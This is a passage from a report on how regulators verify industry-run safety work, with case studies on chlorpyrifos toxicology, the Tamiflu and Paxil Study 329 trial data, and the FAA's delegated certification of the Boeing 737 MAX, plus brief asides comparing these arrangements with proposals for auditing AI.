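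On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the 2020 rule, finding that the department had not adequately justified the exemptions. The ruling restored the older regulations, which apply mainly when a developer has used genetic material from a plant pest, such as the bacterium that many laboratories use to insert genes. A gene-edited plant without such material may therefore still not require review.

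Congress may yet restore a broader exemption, as the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, recommended in January 2026. In *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, the commission argues that agencies should reserve intensive review for novel products and do less review of familiar ones, including gene-edited plants that breeders could have produced by other means. Its main concern is that slow regulation drives research overseas.

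### A pesticide study that outsiders reanalysed

Pesticide makers cannot exempt themselves in this way and must submit many toxicology studies to regulators, but they normally choose and pay the commercial laboratories that run them. The insecticide chlorpyrifos is an example of how this can go wrong.

In 1998 a laboratory working for the manufacturer reported on a test of whether chlorpyrifos harmed the developing brains of rats. The laboratory found effects only at the highest dose, where the mothers were also ill, and attributed the pups' smaller brains to poor nutrition. The manufacturer relied on that conclusion in applications as late as 2015.

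For *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* (2018), Mie, Rudén and Grandjean obtained the full report through freedom of information laws and reanalysed the raw data. They found that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, was 8 to 11 percent shorter relative to brain weight in pups on the low and middle doses than in the controls. The laboratory had averaged its measurements across brain regions, which can hide damage to one of them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) criticised this averaging in 2000 as an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data", but apparently never asked for a correction.

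The laboratory had also failed to show that it could detect the effects of a substance known to harm the developing brain, as test laboratories are required to do. It used lead for this check and found no effect on the animals' behaviour.

The reanalysis has limits. It relies on six pups of each sex per dose, and the researchers focused on the cerebellum, one of nine measurements, after published summary data had hinted at an effect there. They say their findings may not apply to other pesticides. Even so, the low-dose result should have prompted further investigation, and regulators had the data for almost 20 years.

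### Paying for studies through a public agency

Mie and colleagues recommend that regulators commission the safety studies and choose laboratories that have shown they can do the tests properly. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* (2021) proposes that manufacturers pay fees to public agencies to cover core toxicology studies at laboratories the manufacturers neither control nor fund directly. Companies would still bear the cost, but laboratories would no longer depend on them for contracts. There are similar proposals for AI tests.

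The European Parliament called for something along these lines in October 2017. A month later Euros Jones of the European Crop Protection Association, which represents pesticide makers, gave the industry's reply to a workshop in Berlin. Jones (2017), in *Public availability and financing of studies*, listed four ways to make studies more independent:

- an authority approves each study before the company commissions it
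- the company pays the authority, which chooses the laboratory
- the company pays the authority to do the study itself
- the authority funds studies from its own budget, perhaps through a tax or fee on the industry

Jones argued against all of this, saying that building up public bodies to carry out every study would take many years and put Europe out of step with other countries. Jones also asked whether campaign groups would stop challenging the independence of studies if the system changed. Testbiotech's response to G-TwYST suggests that some would not.

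The industry's strongest objection is that new tests would use more animals. G-TwYST used 1,160 rats to confirm EFSA's earlier conclusion about one type of maize. This is a good argument against routinely repeating studies, but a much weaker one against the fee proposal, because the unaffiliated laboratory could do the original study in place of the company's contractor.

### Good laboratory practice and the Hamburg allegations

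Jones wanted "independent verification" of studies rather than independent ownership, and said the existing system already provided it through good laboratory practice (GLP). GLP is a set of rules for safety studies that requires a laboratory to write a plan in advance, record what it does, check its own work through a quality assurance unit, and keep the data for government inspectors. US authorities introduced the rules in the late 1970s after discovering widespread fraud at Industrial Bio-Test, a large contract laboratory, and the OECD later adopted an international version.

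Barrow and Conrad (2005), in *Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists*, make the fullest case for relying on these rules. They argue that GLP gives regulators access to the raw data and good reason to believe that a laboratory followed its protocol, took the measurements it claims and reported them accurately. They also call it unscientific to discount a study merely because of who paid for it. Barrow worked for Dow Chemical, a maker of chlorpyrifos, and Conrad for the chemical industry's American trade association.

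Even if GLP works as they describe, it does not ensure that a study addresses the right question or that its conclusions follow from its data. The chlorpyrifos study was a GLP study, and its records were good enough for outsiders to find the problem two decades later. This supports the industry's argument that verification is possible, but someone also needs the time and motive to do it. The manufacturer had submitted 100 unpublished studies for the EU's latest review of chlorpyrifos, probably tens of thousands of pages.

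Fraud is a more direct challenge, because a report based on false records will still match them when an inspector checks. In 2019, allegations of fraud emerged against the Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT), a GLP-certified laboratory in Hamburg. In an open letter, *Fraud at GLP-certified laboratories* (2020), Citizens for Science in Pesticide Regulation, a coalition of more than 140 organisations, said that staff had replaced dead animals with live ones and recorded tumours as inflammation, and that inspectors had failed to notice for 15 years. The coalition added that LPT had supplied 24 of the studies behind the EU's 2017 renewal of glyphosate's approval.

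The coalition wants to end testing by industry, and its letter does not prove what happened at LPT or give evidence that the laboratory falsified any of the glyphosate studies. If the main allegations are true, however, they are strong evidence against the claim that GLP inspections provide enough verification.

They would support the fee proposal less clearly. A laboratory working for a public agency could also falsify records to save money or conceal a mistake. It would have less reason to make a product look safe, particularly if, as the coalition suggests, it did not know whose product it was testing. Sending some studies to a second laboratory would catch fraud better, but would require the repeated animal tests that the industry opposes.

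### The EU's reform of 2019

EU Regulation 2019/1381 made studies more open, but companies still commission them. It has applied since March 2021 and covers pesticides, GM crops, food additives and other products that EFSA assesses.

A company must now notify EFSA when it commissions a study to support an application, giving the study's title and scope, the laboratory and the planned dates. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA. If the company omits a notified study from its application, or includes one it never notified, it must justify this or EFSA will not accept the application. Like the registration of drug trials, this is meant to stop a company from quietly commissioning several studies and submitting the one it likes best, and it should do so at least if the laboratories also follow the rules.

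EFSA must also publish the studies in an application at an early stage, except for information that qualifies as confidential, and ask the public whether other relevant data exist. In 2017 Jones estimated that the public could see only about 6,000 of the roughly 56,000 pages of documents for a typical pesticide. Researchers who want to do what Mie and colleagues did with chlorpyrifos should no longer have to start with a freedom of information request. Publication will not expose a false laboratory record, but it will let more people look for suspicious patterns in the data.

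The regulation's third measure comes closest to independent retesting. In exceptional cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission may ask EFSA to commission an EU-funded study to verify the evidence behind an assessment. A dispute like the one over NK603 would probably qualify. It is unclear whether the Commission has requested any such study. The Commission is unlikely to request many if they resemble G-TwYST, which took four years and nearly €4 million to examine one type of maize.

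## Drug trials and outside access to their data

A drug company, like a pesticide maker, runs or pays for most of the studies of its own product. In the United States, it must then give the data to the FDA, whose staff reanalyse them and can keep the drug off the market. A food company adding a new ingredient faces no comparable review. For a long time, though, many drug trial results went only to the regulator, and doctors chose drugs based on what journals had published.

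### How the FDA reviews a drug

In 1937 an American company dissolved the antibiotic sulfanilamide in a poisonous solvent and sold the mixture as a medicine. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Basic safety tests would have revealed the danger, but no law required them. Congress responded in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which let the FDA review drugs before companies could sell them.

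US law put the burden of proof on the drug company. In 1960 the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in dozens of countries, because the application lacked adequate evidence that the drug was safe. Reports of severe birth defects began arriving from Europe in 1961, and the drug eventually harmed at least 10,000 children. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug works, in addition to proving that it is safe.

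The physician Emilia Javorsky recounts this history in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, but she acknowledges the drawbacks of drug regulation. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending fell roughly eightyfold, and she thinks regulators' growing caution was one of the main causes.

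A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials. According to the biotechnology commission NSCEB, the first tests safety in 15 to 30 people, the second looks for signs of benefit in 50 to 100, and the third compares the drug with another treatment in hundreds or more. The company designs and pays for these trials, but it must register with the FDA any trial it intends to rely on, along with a protocol that fixes in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it must report the results using those methods and supply the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. If the company only had to submit a summary, it could pick whichever outcome looked best.

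Companies also pay for much of the review. In 2024 the FDA as a whole received about $3.6 billion from Congress and $3.3 billion in industry fees, according to NSCEB. The agency and the industry renegotiate the fees and review deadlines every five years, and Congress writes the result into law. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it can't switch to a more lenient reviewer, so the conflict of interest is milder than that of a laboratory competing for a toy maker's business. But the industry has a say in how fast reviewers must work, and an agency that depends on fees for nearly half its income has some reason to keep the industry content.

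### Antidepressant trials in FDA files and in journals

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the journal articles about them. The trials had tested 12 antidepressants on 12,564 patients, and the FDA had approved all 12 drugs.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published, agreeing with the FDA | Published as positive, contradicting the FDA | Not published | Total |
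|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Questionable | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Negative | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |

A doctor who read every article would have found that 48 of 51 trials were positive, or 94 percent. The FDA counted 38 of 74 trials as positive, or 51 percent.

In 11 of the published trials, the drug failed on the main outcome named in the protocol. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable one. The FDA had the protocols, so it knew what the main outcome was supposed to be, but journal readers usually had no way to tell.

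To measure the exaggeration, the team calculated each drug's effect size, the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. The average was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the full FDA data, so the articles made the drugs look about a third more effective. Each drug still beat placebo in the full data, as Psychiatric News pointed out, so the study doesn't show that the FDA approved drugs that don't work.

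Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back the bad results or journals had rejected them. The FDA's newer reviews were on its website, and other researchers had obtained the older ones through freedom of information requests, but few doctors would have looked for them.

### The Tamiflu reports

Governments spent heavily on Roche's influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu), relying on an analysis that outsiders could not check. Before the 2009 pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth. Its health department said the drug would save lives and reduce hospital admissions. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most such claims, and perhaps all of them, to a 2003 article that combined ten of Roche's trials.

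The FDA knew of the same ten trials and had concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications. It made Roche say so on the label and cited the company for breaking the law by claiming otherwise. But it never publicly challenged its parent agency, the health department.

Tom Jefferson was reviewing the evidence on Tamiflu for the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that summarizes medical research. In September 2009 he asked Roche for the unpublished data behind the 2003 article, according to Payne's *Tamiflu* (2012). Eight of the article's ten trials had never been published in full.

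Roche first declined, saying that another group was starting a similar analysis. It then offered the data on the condition that the reviewers sign an agreement to keep both the data and the agreement secret, which they refused to do. In December, after the team questioned in the BMJ whether the drug reduced complications, Roche promised to release "full study reports" on the ten trials within days, but it sent about 3,200 pages of extracts instead.

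The reviewers wanted the complete clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators. Each can run to thousands of pages and includes the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables of results. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes how IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing treatments, compared these reports with other sources. The study reports gave complete information on 90 percent of the items it checked, compared with 46 percent for journal articles and 51 percent for trial registry entries.

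Over the next year and a half Roche sent nothing more, saying variously that the team already had all the detail it needed, that some team members lacked objectivity, and that assessing the drug was a job for regulators. In 2011 the team obtained tens of thousands of pages from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) through a freedom of information request. But Roche had not given the EMA the full reports on at least 15 trials, apparently because the agency had never asked for them.

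The BMJ put the correspondence online in October 2012. In April 2013, Roche offered the team reports on all 74 of its trials, with patients' details and commercially sensitive material removed (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*). The offer came just over three and a half years after Jefferson's first request.

Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) analysed 20 trials of Tamiflu, with 9,623 participants, in *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. In adults, the drug shortened symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions. One extra person felt nauseous for every 28 adults treated, and one extra vomited for every 22. People who took the drug preventively were less likely to fall ill with influenza.

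The reports also showed why the claim about complications was hard to assess. None of the trials had defined pneumonia. Patients on Tamiflu had fewer reported cases, but the difference wasn't significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. In 11 of the Tamiflu trials, the placebo didn't look identical to the drug, so some people may have guessed which they were taking. The team also learned of serious adverse events in trials whose published articles had reported none.

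Researchers with access to the data still disagreed. In *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (2015), Dobson, Whitley and colleagues analysed individual patients' data from nine Roche trials with 4,328 participants and reached a more favourable conclusion. Among patients with confirmed influenza, those on Tamiflu recovered about 25 hours sooner than those on placebo. Fewer needed antibiotics for a chest complication (4.9 percent, against 8.7 percent), and fewer went to hospital (0.6 percent, against 1.7 percent). Roche supplied the data and paid for the work through a foundation, but neither had a role in the analysis, according to acknowledgements reproduced by CEBM, an evidence-based medicine centre at Oxford.

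The two teams disagreed mainly about which patients to count. Dobson and colleagues emphasised infected patients, since an antiviral drug can hardly help anyone else. The Cochrane team counted everyone treated, which is closer to what happens when a doctor prescribes Tamiflu without waiting for a test. Focusing on infected patients may also skew the comparison. The trials identified infection partly by a rise in antibodies, and the Cochrane team found that fewer patients on Tamiflu had such a rise. If the drug itself suppresses antibodies, some infected patients on Tamiflu would have gone uncounted, and those who were counted would no longer be comparable with the infected patients on placebo.

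The hospital admissions result also rests on small numbers, since those percentages would come to only about 50 admissions even if all 4,328 patients had been infected. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) later pooled 15 trials with 6,166 patients and found no association between the drug and fewer admissions. It too counted only confirmed infections, so the choice of patients can't explain why its result differs from Dobson's.

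Jefferson was not neutral by the end. He sued Roche for fraud under an American law that lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered, and dropped the case in July 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hoffmann-La Roche Whistleblower Drops Tamiflu Fraud Suit* (2023). But the Cochrane team had put the study reports online, so others could check the evidence for themselves.

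For a pandemic stockpile, the most important question was whether Tamiflu prevents deaths among the severely ill. Observational studies suggest that it does. *Antivirals for treatment of severe influenza*, a 2024 review of randomised trials, describes the effect on deaths as very uncertain. The introduction to *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization* cites only one randomised trial that had compared the drug with ordinary supportive care in severely ill hospital patients. That trial's main analysis covered 74 people. Releasing data from the older trials could not settle the question because the necessary trials had not been run.

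### Study 329

Study 329 tested paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, in a trial of 275 adolescents with depression. The drug's maker, now called GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran the trial in the 1990s and gave each patient a placebo, paroxetine or an older antidepressant for eight weeks. A 2001 article in a child psychiatry journal concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective. The FDA never approved the drug for this age group, but American doctors may prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses, and the article was influential.

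In 2013 an international group of researchers began asking companies to correct misreported trials, and encouraged independent teams to do so if the companies would not. GSK declined to correct Study 329, saying the article on the trial reflected its authors' "honestly-held views". *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) then reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol.

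Depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. Chance could easily explain a difference that small, and the protocol had set four points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The team's figures matched those in GSK's clinical study report. The article's favourable results came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol. According to GSK's report, the company chose them about two months before it learned which patients had received which drug, but GSK never produced a document to confirm this, although the team asked repeatedly.

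The harms were harder to establish. The article reported suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in five patients on paroxetine and one on placebo. GSK's study report listed seven and one, mostly under the heading "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues counted 11 and two, partly because they included the period when patients were coming off the drug.

For this, the team wanted the forms on which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient. GSK made all 275 available, about 77,000 pages, but only through a remote desktop so cumbersome that one person had to do most of the reading. The team read 93 of them, concentrating on patients who had left the trial or become suicidal. The 31 paroxetine forms recorded 159 adverse events, whereas GSK's list had 136 for the same patients. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

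Le Noury and colleagues concede that a team brought together by doubts about a study may be biased. They coded the adverse events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, but they accept that other reasonable choices would give different totals. They also did no statistical tests on the harms. Their finding that the drug did not work is more secure because it matches the company's own numbers.

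GSK agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle US charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine (Paxil) for adolescents. The journal that published Study 329, a trial of the drug in adolescents, added no warning to the article until 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, Gizmodo reported in *Judge Kills Lawsuit Against Infamous Study That Might Have Increased Teen Suicides*. Outsiders had obtained the trial records and published their analysis a decade before the warning, but no one could make the journal act on it.

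### What has opened up since

New York's attorney general sued GSK in 2004 for suppressing and misreporting its data on paroxetine in children, and GSK agreed to post details of its trials online, an early advance in outside access to trial data. Other researchers used the posted results to show that Avandia, GSK's diabetes drug, might be causing heart attacks. The EMA suspended Avandia in 2010.

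The leading journals' 2005 registration rule made it harder to hide a trial, but it did not require anyone to report the results. A 2007 US law required the sponsors of many trials to post summary results on a public registry, normally within a year of completion. In a 2020 Lancet paper, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that, of 4,209 trials with results due, 41 percent had posted them on time and 64 percent had posted them at all. Companies complied more often than universities. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for failing to report, but it had not yet fined anyone.

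The EMA went further in 2014 by adopting a policy of publishing clinical study reports after deciding on a drug. The first reports appeared in October 2016, letting anyone download the kind of document Jefferson had spent years requesting. The agency suspended most of this work in 2018 as it prepared to leave London because of Brexit, and resumed it in 2023. *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012), written by European regulators, had supported greater openness but warned that outsiders' analyses could also be poor or partisan.

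Individual patients' records need more protection because a few details can identify someone. Companies therefore set up platforms where researchers apply for access and work on the records without taking them away. When GSK announced its platform in 2012, applicants needed a reasonable scientific question, a research protocol and a promise to publish, according to CIDRAP News' *BMJ renews pressure on Roche to release all Tamiflu trial data*. Some proposals for auditing AI systems describe a similar arrangement.

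Researchers have made only modest use of these platforms. Navar and colleagues reported in JAMA in 2016 that three of them offered data from 3,255 trials, and that researchers had requested data from 15.5 percent of those trials. Most of the available trials had therefore received no outside check of this kind. The low demand is not surprising, because reanalysis takes months and rarely advances a researcher's career.

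Many medical journals now require authors to say whether they will share their data. Naudet, in *Medical journal requirements for clinical trial data sharing*, objects that such statements do not ensure sharing. Naudet and colleagues had earlier tested two journals with a stricter policy, the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, by requesting the data from 37 trials. They obtained usable data for 17 and fully reproduced the main results of 14. This is encouraging for those 17 trials, but the 20 teams that did not provide usable data may have had more to hide.

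The FDA was slower to release its files on drugs it had turned down. It explains each rejection in a letter to the company, and companies used to decide what to tell the public. Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases and reported in the BMJ in 2015 that the releases left out about 85 percent of the agency's points. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about drugs it had since approved. That September it released 89 more and said it would publish new ones promptly. NSCEB complains that the agency redacts the letters so heavily that they alarm investors without helping other developers learn what went wrong.

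### Trials that a public body would commission

Even with full access to the data, outsiders can study only the trials a company has chosen to run. Marcia Angell, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, proposed in 2004 that drug companies pay a share of their revenue to a new institute within the US National Institutes of Health. The institute would hire independent researchers to design the trials, analyse the data and decide what to publish. No payment would be tied to a particular drug. The proposal closely resembles the fee scheme for pesticide studies.

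The institute would be expensive, since it would have to replace most of what the industry now spends on trials. In principle, companies would pay the same amount indirectly. But a company that risks its own money has good reason to abandon a weak drug early, and it would lose much of that incentive if its rivals shared the cost.

Delay is a more serious objection. If the institute had a queue, patients would wait longer for useful drugs, and companies would lose months of patent protection. NSCEB reports that developers are already moving trials to countries such as Australia and China, partly because American procedures are slow.

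Officials would also have to choose which drugs to test. They could choose poorly or give in to lobbying, and a company with an unfashionable idea could no longer pay for its own trial to prove them wrong. An institute could leave the early phases to companies and run only the final trials before approval, but it would still have to decide which drugs entered those trials.

These are strong reasons not to hand every approval trial to a public body, especially because Oostrom found that selective publication explained most of the advantage drugs show in trials funded by their manufacturers. Enforcing the rules on trial registration and reporting would remove much of that bias at far less cost.

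The case for public trials is better for drugs already on sale, because a trial then delays nobody's treatment. Since 2005 Italy has charged drug companies 5 percent of what they spend promoting drugs to doctors, and its medicines agency has used the money for independent research on rare diseases, drug safety and comparisons between treatments. In its first three years the programme funded 151 studies for about €78 million.

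A taxpayer-funded American trial shows why companies leave some of these comparisons undone. Genentech sold both Lucentis, a drug for a common cause of blindness that cost about $2,000 a dose, and Avastin, a cancer drug that eye doctors were using instead at about $50 a dose. The company had little to gain from finding out whether Avastin worked as well. The National Eye Institute paid for the comparison, and in 2011 the researchers reported that the two drugs preserved sight equally well.

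Tamiflu would have been another good candidate. Hanula and colleagues still call for a trial large enough to show whether it keeps high-risk patients out of hospital. At $35 million, the average Oostrom gives for a late-stage trial, such a trial would have cost about 2 percent of what the United States had spent on its Tamiflu stockpile by 2009.

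## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification delegated to the manufacturer

The FDA's statisticians reanalyse a drug company's data, but the FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner itself, so it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer. Boeing employees made many of the decisions about whether the 737 MAX met the agency's rules. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that the FAA had only partly understood pushed the nose down.

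### How the FAA delegates

An airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. Manufacturers' employees may work on both.

Federal law lets the FAA delegate the testing and inspection needed for a certificate to a qualified private person. The FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), the rule that set up the present system, let more organisations qualify and gave them more tasks. An authorised company pays the employees in its certification unit, but they act for the FAA when they judge whether a part complies. The rest of the company is not supposed to put pressure on them. The FAA decides which judgements to make itself. AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* cites a report by Congress's auditors that put the delegated share of certification work at more than 90 percent.

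After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, led by a former head of the US accident investigation board. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), shows why the agency delegates so much. Boeing's authorised unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. To do all the work itself, the FAA would have to hire hundreds of specialists, often in competition with Boeing. Most aviation regulators delegate for similar reasons, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best.

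### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX was the 737's twelfth derivative, so Boeing applied to amend an existing certificate. It had to show that the changed parts, and any parts those changes affected, met the rules, but it did not have to reassess the rest.

The MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

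Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. It indicated to the FAA that the system would rarely activate, and the agency did not review it in detail. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds because the aircraft handled unacceptably as it approached a stall. The company sent the FAA no documents detailing the increase in power, according to a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general that the Los Angeles Times described in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

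The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not. Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual for pilots.

The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety assessments for its own review but later delegated them to Boeing's unit. It received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. Two of the assumptions behind the safety case look weak.

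One of Boeing's assumptions was that pilots would need four seconds to notice and correct a malfunction. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what is about to fail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies supporting the guidance, and cited a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the problem. The FAA shares the blame for this assumption.

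Boeing classed an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", which meant that its probability could be no more than one in ten million. In its safety assessment, Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be flying in a particular range of conditions, so the system itself could fail as often as once in ten thousand and still meet the target. The review panel said this was not a standard way to show compliance. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two.

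### The two crashes

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, reconstructs both accidents from the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations.

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry did not mention the switches. The next day, with a different crew flying, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

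On 7 November the FAA ordered operators to add instructions for dealing with a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, but it let the aircraft keep flying. On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other countries had done so.

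### Disclosure, pressure and staffing

Boeing had not properly described the system to the FAA, so the agency could not properly assess it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA specialists had known the full details, they would probably have required a separate analysis of this new use of the stabiliser. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

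It is harder to say how much of this was deliberate. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that House investigators blamed a "culture of concealment". In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials responsible for training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him. But some FAA staff knew that MCAS had changed and didn't tell the colleagues who needed to know. The inspector general found poor communication "both between Boeing and FAA, as well as within FAA", according to Insurance Journal (2020).

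Pressure on the delegated employees was a separate problem. The review panel found signs of it, and the FAA had already made a formal finding after interviewing these employees. Employees had to try to resolve questions within Boeing's unit first. Boeing let them contact the FAA directly only to clarify a documented method of showing compliance, and they then had to summarize the conversation for the unit. The inspector general's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, concluded that the unit's structure did not ensure that its staff were adequately independent.

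It is unclear how far this pressure affected the decisions on MCAS. A company can also influence a test without delegated authority. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the work to return the MAX to service, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

The FAA also had too few people to check what Boeing did send. Its engineers had to review the work the agency had not delegated while also supervising Boeing's unit, and some were new to the job. The panel believed that MCAS would probably have had a safer design if the FAA had been directly involved in certifying it.

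These failures need different remedies. More engineers would not necessarily have found a change missing from the certification plans, and fuller disclosure would have helped less if nobody had time to read the documents. The panel argued that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. That is reasonable, but the FAA delegates partly because it lacks staff, which also makes it hard to stay involved.

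### The 2020 law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. It must also approve each of the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and the law authorised extra money for the agency to hire specialists.

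In 2022 the FAA gave manufacturers' employees who do delegated certification work the right to speak to its certification officials at any time, according to the FAA's account of how it certifies aircraft. Manufacturers must investigate every allegation of interference and report the result, so the company still investigates itself first.

The law also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. The panel, which included people from NASA, airlines and labour unions, reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its authorised unit had made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021 remain open. One is to update the rule that lets manufacturers certify a changed aircraft without reassessing the whole design.

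### The door plug and the powers Boeing has regained

In January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. In response, the FAA limited Boeing's MAX production to 38 aircraft a month.

This was a manufacturing fault, and delegation does not explain why the final check missed it. In 2019 the FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for every MAX, so it had approved this aircraft itself. An inspector at the end of the line can't easily see bolts behind a finished cabin wall. The accident is therefore a stronger reason to put government inspectors on the factory floor, where they can watch the work, than to require a government employee to sign the final certificate.

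The FAA has since used much the same argument to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. It renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September, the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks, freeing inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) said that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether it or Boeing issued the certificates.

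Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the company with the regulator, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own. The announcement also gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how close the results were or how many defects either inspection might have missed.

The FAA raised its limit on 737 MAX production to 42 aircraft a month in 2025 and 47 in 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

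Boeing has not regained the same freedom over new designs. The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, and said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). It also required changes to the flight-control software and the warnings pilots receive. The larger MAX 10 followed in October, and its approval triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

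The inspector general has begun another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, as Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports.

### Why flying is so safe anyway

Defenders of delegation can cite an excellent safety record. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but delegated certification played no known part in that accident.

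This is good evidence that flying can be very safe when certification is delegated, but weaker evidence that delegation makes it safe, because pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and backup systems also contribute. Airlines and manufacturers also have a strong commercial interest in avoiding crashes, which are hard to hide.

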